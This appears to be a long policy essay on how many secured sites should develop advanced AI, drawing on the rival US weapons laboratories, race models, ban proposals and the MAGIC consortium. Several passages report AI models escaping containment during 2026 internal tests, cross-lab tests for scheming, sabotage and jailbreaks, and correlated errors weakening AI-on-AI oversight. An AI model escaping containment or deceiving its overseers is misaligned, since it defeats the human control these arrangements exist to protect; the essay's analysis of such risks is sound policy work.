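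The rival methods ended up as stages of one process. The heat plant enriched the uranium slightly, the membrane plant enriched it further and the magnets completed the enrichment. Probably no single method could have produced enough for a bomb by August 1945. The membrane and magnet plants each cost roughly half a billion dollars at the time, so these were not cheap early trials. The government paid because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The choice of methods also shows that an early trial can mislead, because the government dropped centrifuges, which later proved so efficient that Urenco built its business on them.

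Los Alamos also pursued two bomb designs in parallel. The simpler one used a gun to fire one piece of bomb material into another. In 1944 scientists found that plutonium from the reactors would start its chain reaction too early for this to work. A small group had been studying the other design, implosion, since 1943, so the laboratory already had an alternative. One organisation ran all these efforts, and a single laboratory developed both bomb designs, so the Manhattan Project is better evidence for pursuing several approaches at once than for using separate laboratories.

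### Why did the United States open a second weapons laboratory?

The physicist Edward Teller wanted a second laboratory because he thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949, had made the matter seem urgent. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, resisted. Robert Oppenheimer and the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, were the leading opponents. Critics worried that a new laboratory would take scarce scientists from Los Alamos and disrupt the work it was meant to speed up.

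Teller took his campaign to Congress and the military, and by early 1952 the AEC could no longer resist a second laboratory. Hacker (1993) argues in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* that the usual story of Teller against Oppenheimer is incomplete. The physicist Ernest Lawrence already had a site at Livermore, California, where he was building a giant particle accelerator to make nuclear materials. The accelerator failed, but the site had buildings, and some of his young colleagues had just successfully measured a hydrogen bomb experiment. Oppenheimer and Dean both later testified that the available site and staff had helped change their minds. The country got its second laboratory partly because one was easy to start, so the decision is weak evidence that one was needed.

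Livermore opened on 2 September 1952 with 123 staff, about 50 of them still at Berkeley. Two months later Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, so Teller's complaint looks weak in hindsight.

Livermore's first test, in March 1953, was meant to destroy a 90-metre tower but left more than half of it standing, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002). The second test also failed. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had heard Livermore's supporters promise fresh thinking and asked "Where are the new ideas?", according to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020). A third test failed in 1954, but the government kept funding Livermore, which had well over a thousand staff by that September.

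The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) is the fullest assessment of the two laboratories, and was written for the agency that now runs them. It treats the early failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at bomb design. That reading is generous, because Hacker describes novices reworking ideas that Los Alamos had passed over, and inexperience would explain the failures just as well.

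Livermore's designs began to succeed in 1955. In 1957 the laboratory got the job of designing a warhead for Polaris, a missile small enough to launch from a submarine, and the first submarine armed with Polaris sailed in 1960. The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies credit this rivalry with smaller warheads and safer ones, including some whose explosives are very hard to set off by accident. Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* notes that the laboratories adopted different strategies despite having essentially identical missions.

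Nobody can say how many of these achievements a single laboratory with twice the budget would have managed. Most of them were better weapons, and an AI laboratory that builds a more capable system before its rival does hasn't necessarily made anyone safer.

### How do the two laboratories check each other?

During the Cold War, a nuclear test usually settled whether a design worked. Reviews between the laboratories were less formal, though they became more common after Livermore's failures. In one case, Livermore had already begun testing its plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion when Los Alamos showed that it couldn't work.

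The United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, so the laboratories now depend on computer simulations that they can't check against new tests. The two laboratories use different programs and different models of how plutonium behaves. According to the National Academies, similar results from such different methods give both laboratories more confidence, and when the results differ, the laboratories look for the reason.

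Since about 2008, a formal process has supported the directors' annual reports on the weapons. Each director chooses issues about the weapons his laboratory is responsible for, and a cleared team from the other laboratory assesses them with its own models. The team reports directly to that director. No funding depends on the result, so neither laboratory has much reason to try to make the other look bad.

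When both laboratories competed to design a replacement warhead in the 2000s, each had to criticise the other's design in a large meeting that included officials from the agencies that would choose the winner. The reviews improved both designs but caused resentment that lasted for years.

The reviews have caught some errors, though it wasn't always the rival laboratory that found them. At Sandia, which makes the non-nuclear parts, internal reviews missed a mathematical error in a safety system. A British reviewer who hadn't worked on weapons systems found it. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how badly plutonium deteriorates with age until someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not weapons, suggested a better way to study it. A reviewer with a different background may be more useful than a second laboratory.

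A rival lab's review can also be wrong. Washington Monthly reports that near the end of the Cold War, Livermore reviewed a Los Alamos warhead, the W88, and mistakenly concluded that it was unsafe. At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016), the study's co-chair Paul Peercy said that the two laboratories' models give different answers and asked, "So the question is, which one is right?" Disagreement shows that at least one laboratory is wrong, but finding out which may take an experiment that neither can do.

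### Is the review really independent?

The National Academies' study found the reviews "healthy and robust" and recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep using different methods. It raised a concern that the laboratories were becoming too alike, but did not find that this had done damage. Staff and managers were moving between the laboratories, and officials were encouraging the two to share programs and ways of analysing data. A congressman later asked the co-chairs about the risk if the two laboratories had identical boards. They replied that there would be no problem as long as each director stayed vigilant. That is a weak safeguard, because a director who has spent a career at both laboratories may share the assumptions that need challenging.

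The study looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear cases. But without nuclear tests, an error that both laboratories missed could stay hidden indefinitely. Much of the evidence also came from the laboratories themselves. When the congressman asked whether any of the authors had contracts with the laboratories, the co-chairs described the vetting process without answering yes or no.

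Checking takes a lot of work. Each of the three nuclear weapons laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them purely internal. In 1996 and 1997, teams spent a long time independently assessing the same warhead, but the laboratories then switched to smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. According to the National Academies, the greatest benefit may come before the reviewers arrive, because designers often find their own mistakes while preparing. A single AI site could get that benefit by inviting outside reviewers.

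Reviewers need to know the secrets they are checking, so each one is another person who could leak them, as Klaus Fuchs did. Rivalry between sites also helps outsiders learn about the work, though more innocently than spying does. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told Washington Monthly that people at Los Alamos were his best source on the shortcomings of a Livermore project.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

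In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first exercise of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the standard paid developer API and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

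| OpenAI's test | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying a developer's instructions when a user contradicts them | Best of all, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Generally worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without looking them up | Declined up to 70% of questions, and were often wrong when they did answer |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving the people in charge | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, and Opus 4 did worse |

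On the factual questions, o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up. This suggests that the companies balanced caution and usefulness differently.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as helping with misuse, flattering users and sabotage. It found no serious misalignment in any of them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 behaved most reliably, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often helped with harmful requests, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

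The exercise seems to have confirmed known problems more than it found new ones. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own research priorities, though a company has an interest in saying that it already knew. The clearest gain came from Anthropic's tests for things that OpenAI did not usually examine, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing by its users.

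OpenAI also warned against sweeping comparisons. People had developed some of its test conversations by looking for weaknesses in particular models, and OpenAI replayed them to other models, which may have different weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automated grader's mistakes. A second laboratory makes errors too, so somebody has to check its work as well.

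Neither company tested the other's containment, so the exercise gave no warning of the escapes in 2026. OpenAI had described relaxing safeguards for tests of dangerous capabilities as "common practice", and a rival that does the same is unlikely to report it as an error. A useful exchange between sealed sites would have to include inspectors who could examine the machines, the network and the test procedures.

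### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Separate laboratories increasingly use AI to check their work, so it matters whether their models miss the same errors. Two models that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but five in a hundred if the second misses half of what the first missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when built by different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also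 found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

Matching mistakes are especially dangerous when one system checks another, because two systems that give the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other. These measurements come from multiple-choice questions and from models that companies have since replaced, so the 60% figure shouldn't be applied directly to a review of a safety experiment in 2026. But the likely causes remain, since companies still train on much of the same public text with similar methods, and distillation can pass one model's mistakes to another.

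Models from different companies do differ in how they weigh competing principles. Researchers working with Anthropic wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between such principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did some models from the same company. But many of these choices have no agreed right answer, and models that disagree about them can still overlook the same bug.

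If a government wants a second AI site as a check, it could ask the site to use different training data and methods, and give it some reviewers who have never worked at the first. This would cost more than copying the first site, and the resulting model might be less capable. The weapons laboratories have a similar extra expense because they maintain two sets of simulation programs.

### Two companies and the same branch of mathematics

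On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had been testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. They don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

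The two discoveries are a limited form of independent confirmation. They show that more than one laboratory's models can now find weaknesses of this kind, whereas a single discovery might have been a fluke or the product of a method that nobody else was likely to try. But the companies didn't say that they had found the same weaknesses, or that either had checked the other's work.

Perfect secrecy at either company would not have prevented the other's discovery. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and exact timelines, but acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". They are moving their systems to the newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

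Similar training and methods probably made both companies more likely to reach such results within months of each other. The similarity that makes two labs poor at catching each other's errors therefore also shortens the time either can keep a discovery to itself. A government with only one site might not notice this. It could reasonably assume that nobody else had the result, and give banks and hospitals too long to replace their cryptography.

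Withholding the methods also prevents most outside cryptographers from checking the findings or looking for related weaknesses. As a compromise based on the weapons laboratories' arrangement, a few cleared people at each company could examine the other's results and report privately to its management. The US government is well placed to arrange this because both companies told it about their findings early.

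## Does a second lab start a race?

Rival labs may catch each other's errors, but each also has a reason to finish first and can save time by skipping precautions. Several mathematical models of how this pressure changes as labs join suggest that a second lab can start a race, although the danger depends heavily on what the labs know about each other and how much they mind losing.

### What does each lab choose?

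*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses how cautious to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

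Two other numbers matter, µ and e. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is 2, the largest possible gap in capability between two teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have the same caution, s, and one of them considers being slightly less careful. For each unit of caution it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. The cost is a higher chance of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

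s = µ / (e × n),

or at full caution if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless.

### Two labs and five

With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each lab knows | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
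| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

The zero is fragile. If µ were 1.5, two labs that knew nothing would have a 25% chance of disaster.

When each lab knows only its own capability, a strong lab expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one has to take risks. At an enmity of 1, a lab's caution is its capability divided by the number of labs, up to a maximum of 1. A lab with a capability of 1 therefore chooses a caution of 0.5 if it has one rival and 0.2 if it has four.

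When every lab's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose two labs have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. The leader chooses a caution of 0.3, because if it were any more cautious, the other lab could overtake it by abandoning all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If a third lab with a capability of 1.4 joins, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

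A lone lab has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions. With public capabilities, the average risk is zero with one lab, 42% with two, 53% with three, 61% with four and 67% with five. The second lab therefore adds the most danger, but it also adds the most redundancy. Redundancy requires only a second working site, so one organisation with two sites gets it without creating the rival that a race requires.

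Adding labs can lower the risk in this model. When µ is 10, skill matters far more than cutting corners. If each lab knows only its own capability, the risk then falls from 1.3% with two labs to 0.5% with five, because only weak labs cut corners and a weak lab is less likely to beat four others than one. If the same labs knew each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 10% with two labs to 22% with five.

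Reducing enmity can help as much as reducing the number of labs. With µ back at 2 and capabilities public, halving the enmity among five labs lowers the risk from 67% to 45%, close to the risk with two bitter rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

The percentages follow from assumptions that make the race unusually harsh, so they aren't forecasts. These assumptions are that there is one prize, each lab chooses how cautious to be only once, caution always slows a lab down, and nobody can make or enforce an agreement. The assumption that losing labs can't cause a disaster, however, is too optimistic.

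### Luck, losers and labs that lag behind

Later models changed some of these assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states and let luck affect who wins. How much a lead is worth depends on what they call decisiveness, m. If one side's score is ahead by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)),

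where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At an m of 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time, so there is little point in cutting corners for it. At an m of 20 it wins 88% of the time. Risk generally rises with decisiveness.

This changes the earlier result about knowledge. When two states learn how far apart they are, they cut corners if the gap is small but have less reason to if it is large. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, private knowledge becomes safer once m rises above about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time.

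Their historical cases show how both effects could work. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 correctly showed that the race was close, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite. The cases illustrate the model but can't test it, since its makers chose them. Still, an AI lab that boasts about an unreleased model could have a similar effect on its rivals.

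In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause harm. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both states take less care. This version fits AI better, because every lab runs dangerous experiments, including those that will lose the race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models states that can wait until they understand a technology better. A state that is far behind usually has too little chance of winning to gamble. A capable state that is somewhat behind and strongly dislikes its rival is more dangerous, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A well-funded lab that opens late and is hostile to its rival might therefore be worse than one that was never likely to compete. The draft also describes a version of Sagan's overcompensation, in which making a technology safer tempts states to deploy a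 more dangerous form of it.

### The most optimistic lab decides for everyone

Even labs that don't care about winning can make a dangerous choice, because they may disagree about what is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that affects them all, and each judges independently, with some error, whether it is a good idea. The most optimistic judgement therefore decides whether the action is taken.

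Suppose n labs are considering the same risky experiment, which would do more harm than good. If each has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for releases from several sites. In an example from the paper, the net harm is as large as the typical error in a lab's estimate (one standard deviation), so each lab has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the experiment. The last column shows what would happen if the labs voted and all accepted the result.

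| Labs | At least one goes ahead | A majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.2% |

Having more labs makes a wrong decision more likely if each lab acts alone and less likely if they decide together by vote. Both effects depend on the labs making independent errors, so both are weaker if the labs use similar methods and AI models that make the same mistakes.

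A vote also works only if every lab able to do the experiment takes part. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the curse to AI and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. Few of these projects could have competed at the frontier, but a stolen or published model might allow a small group to act.

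Labs can reduce the problem without voting if they know it exists. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents. Bostrom and colleagues had themselves shown that rational agents could allow for it by requiring a bigger expected benefit before they act. Under their assumptions, each of four labs should go ahead only if it estimates a benefit of at least one standard deviation. In the example above, that would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 50% to 9%. But a lab has to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and labs that work in secret may not know this.

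Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If five labs each had a veto over an equally beneficial experiment, at least one would block it 58% of the time. A unanimity rule like Urenco's therefore suits decisions where wrongly approving something is much worse than wrongly blocking it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their view. Mavericks have often brought progress that their contemporaries would have voted down. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. One failure they cite is Thomas Austin's release of a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. He expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.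 An AI system's escape would also be hard to undo, so a good average record for mavericks offers little reassurance about experiments that might allow it.

Scientists have sometimes paused research to decide together how to proceed. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

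### Could several labs avoid a race?

A government can slow several labs at once without merging them, which is Forethought's reply to the case for a single project. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much such a rule might achieve. It considers three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months in the model and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that each lab uses to make its models more capable would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%.

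Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't evidence that a race would be that fast or dangerous. The model is more useful for comparing policies. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only to 54%, because the labs still hurry. A lab that slows down alone also achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals don't slow down as much. The September 2026 accord with the White House sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race.

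In this model, adding labs strengthens the incentive to speed up, because each lab gets the full benefit of its own extra speed but counts only its share of the extra danger. If each lab also brings a fixed danger, the labs may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Labs might also restrain themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once either firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk of disaster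 is low, both firms race. If it is high, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

This is encouraging only if the firms recognise the risk. A firm that wrongly thinks the danger is small will race, and the more firms there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake (the unilateralist's curse).

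Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can hide their internal models for a while, a firm gains more by speeding up, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals increases danger, but the teams in their model choose how cautious to be only once. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep watching each other and adjust, so each can punish the other for speeding up. That seems closer to the position of AI companies that release new models every few months.

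Sealed sites could therefore make a race harder to stop by hiding what each lab has. Gan's model supports this. In the model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But nobody would want labs to publish discoveries that help people build weapons, so outside inspectors would have to report on each lab's progress without revealing how the lab achieved it.

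Labs can also compete to be safer. Forethought suggests that they might examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models are a modest example, and rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore helped produce safer warheads. But customers mostly see finished products. They had no way to compare how well companies contained the agents that escaped during internal tests in 2026, so competition for customers gave the companies little reason to improve containment.

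Putting everyone in one project wouldn't end rivalry either, since its teams could still compete for chips, promotion or credit, but the rivalry would probably be milder. Colleagues who share in a project's success should have low enmity, in the Armstrong model's terms, and their director can order them to wait for a safety review. But the director can also set a deadline that makes every team hurry.

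### How would another country react?

Merging a country's labs leaves its foreign rivals in place, and could make them more hostile. Suppose five companies in two countries have an enmity of 0.5 toward each other. Each government then merges its own companies, leaving two national projects with an enmity of 1. In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, the risk falls only from 45% to 42%. The enmity figures are invented, but a government may well fear losing more than a company does, because it might believe its survival is at stake.

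The model doesn't account for a merged project's ability to pool resources. Forethought notes that combining American computing power could widen the lead over China and give the United States more time to slow down later. But China could respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. The American project might also become bureaucratic, try fewer ideas, or find it politically hard to pause after promising to beat China. If the lead is closer to three months, the United States couldn't slow down for long without losing it.

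*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions behind many calls for a national race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally and know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, partly because superintelligence might make China's nuclear deterrent useless. China would have reason to spy on the project, sabotage it, or make a limited attack on its data centres before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. But a project this big would be very hard to hide, and if China expects to win, the American lead can't be safe. Splitting the project among several sites would make it harder to disable, but wouldn't remove China's motive to attack it.

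Supporters of racing often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view with the following payoffs, in which only the order matters:

| One country's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this model because a country that races alone could still lose control of its AI or provoke a war, and it might not gain lasting dominance even if it finished first. Katzke and Futerman likewise think the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does.

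To see how much trust that takes, suppose a lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4. Each country now does better to hold back if its rival does, but it should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will. If racing each other is so dangerous that each country gets only 1, the threshold falls to 67%. So even governments that prefer restraint may race if they can't check on each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

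A Manhattan Project for AI, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024, could destroy such trust by signaling that the United States meant to race. Rendall and colleagues think that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but might feel forced to if it believed the United States was. (Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers aren't independent support for each other.) Chinese companies have copied American models on a large scale, which shows that they want to catch up. This is compatible with Rendall and colleagues' view, because a company can want to sell models as good as its rivals' without its government seeking military dominance through superintelligence.

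Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The risk would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Sabotage that stops short of war seems more likely, because a government can deny it.

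Most of these international models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that a real race could also involve private companies and smaller states. An agreement between the United States and China would then have to cover companies in both countries, and a third country with enough chips might ignore it.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking an agreement because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful while the same companies develop frontier models and serve ordinary customers, often with the same kinds of chips. Moving the most dangerous research to a few declared sites would give foreign inspectors specific places to inspect. But each government would have to let its rival's experts into the buildings it most wants to protect from spies.

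## How many sites do AI proposals call for, and who would control them?

Existing proposals range from having no site for superintelligence to adding one more frontier developer to those that already exist. They differ on who should control the AI at least as much as on how to contain it.

### None: a ban on superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere, and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges them to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Miotti's earlier essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), argues that nobody knows how to control an AI vastly more capable than people, and that AI's abilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of them. It adds that even if one scientist solved the problem, another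 company or country could still rush ahead with an unsafe system.

Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on a few companies and on buildings that are hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, and anyone with satellite images can see them being built. Countries that joined the treaty would monitor each other, and could use export controls or sanctions against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Miotti concedes that better algorithms and chips could make this kind of monitoring impossible within a few years.

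The essay's main precedent is nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But countries have continued to build them. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested their first bombs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Miotti believes that building superintelligence is itself the fatal step. If he is right, a ban that worked only as well as the nuclear treaty would fail.

The idea has some political support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban the same month, and that the government said it was not the right approach. Des Browne (2026),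 a former British defence secretary, would ban superintelligence on British soil first and then build a coalition of states. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control.

A ban on superintelligence wouldn't remove the need for sealed sites. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a ban on AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks and AI that can plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. Someone would have to test new models to find out whether the ban covered them, and testing whether a model can overthrow a government is among the most dangerous kinds of testing. The bill would also pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place, so that agency would decide how many sites to allow.

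Other supporters want a ban that could be lifted. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Yoshua Bengio was among the first to sign, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). He has also proposed laboratories for building very capable AI, which is consistent with a ban that lasts only until somebody knows how to build it safely.

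According to Marketing AI Institute, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball objected that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it. Ball argued that someone would therefore need permission to try, and that the ban would lead to a single government-run site, which Ball considers the worst possible way to build it. This objection is a serious problem for a ban that ends when scientists agree superintelligence is safe, but it doesn't apply to a permanent ban. Supporters of a temporary ban can reply that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems first, though the lessons may not apply to superintelligence.

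Researchers at the AI Futures Project think people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### One: the Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the best-known proposal for exactly one site. Miotti co-wrote it three years before calling for no sites. It proposes a treaty that would create a single secure facility and make advanced AI development illegal everywhere else. Companies could still make narrow AI, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins.

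The treaty would define "advanced" by the amount of computing used in training. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cloud-computing companies would enforce by refusing larger jobs. That was strict even in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used about 20 times as much according to an estimate in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

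Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a single facility because a system could become dangerous during training, before anyone audits the finished model. They say overseers therefore need to watch training constantly and be able to stop it, and they conclude that this requires a monopoly. That conclusion seems too strong, since a government with enough inspectors could watch training at three sites, and Senator Kelly's plan would put examiners inside every leading company. The argument does support having no more sites than competent inspectors can cover.

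The facility would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable ones; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The members would share the benefits, which would probably start with scientific and medical discoveries. Sharing them would give countries with no chance of building frontier AI a reason to join and enforce the ban.

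Its security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons laboratory, with an air gap, compartmentalized work and monitoring of scientists' private lives. Staff who revealed secrets could go to prison, and those who left couldn't do similar work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral, stable country such as Singapore as the host. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets, but Soviet spies infiltrated that project.

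The main scientific objection to a single site is that its researchers may try too few ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues, who wrote the leading proposal for one site, largely accept this and say that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat weaken security and control.

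Another difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. In response, Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. Each reduction would make the ban harder to enforce and extend it to more companies and universities, including some with no interest in frontier AI. Their paper leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

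### One project as a way to end a halt

A single project could also come at the end of a ban instead of the beginning. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries that would limit the computing used to train an AI. One possible condition for raising the limit is that the signatories have set up a global project, which could then exceed the old limit while it still applied to everybody else.

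The reason for having a single project is to remove competition. Several companies say they would like to slow down and spend more on safety but can't, because a rival would overtake them. Whether or not that is their real reason, they couldn't give it if there were only one project.

Finke rates each possible condition by four standards. A global project scores high on ease of verification, because it either exists or doesn't. It gets only a medium score for showing whether the danger has fallen, because opening a laboratory doesn't make AI safe, and the project would still have to decide when it was safe to go further. It scores low on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty.

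The main objection, reflected in the low score for sovereignty, is that the project could become powerful compared with any one of its members, so each government has a reason not to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could also keep the halt in force by staying out.

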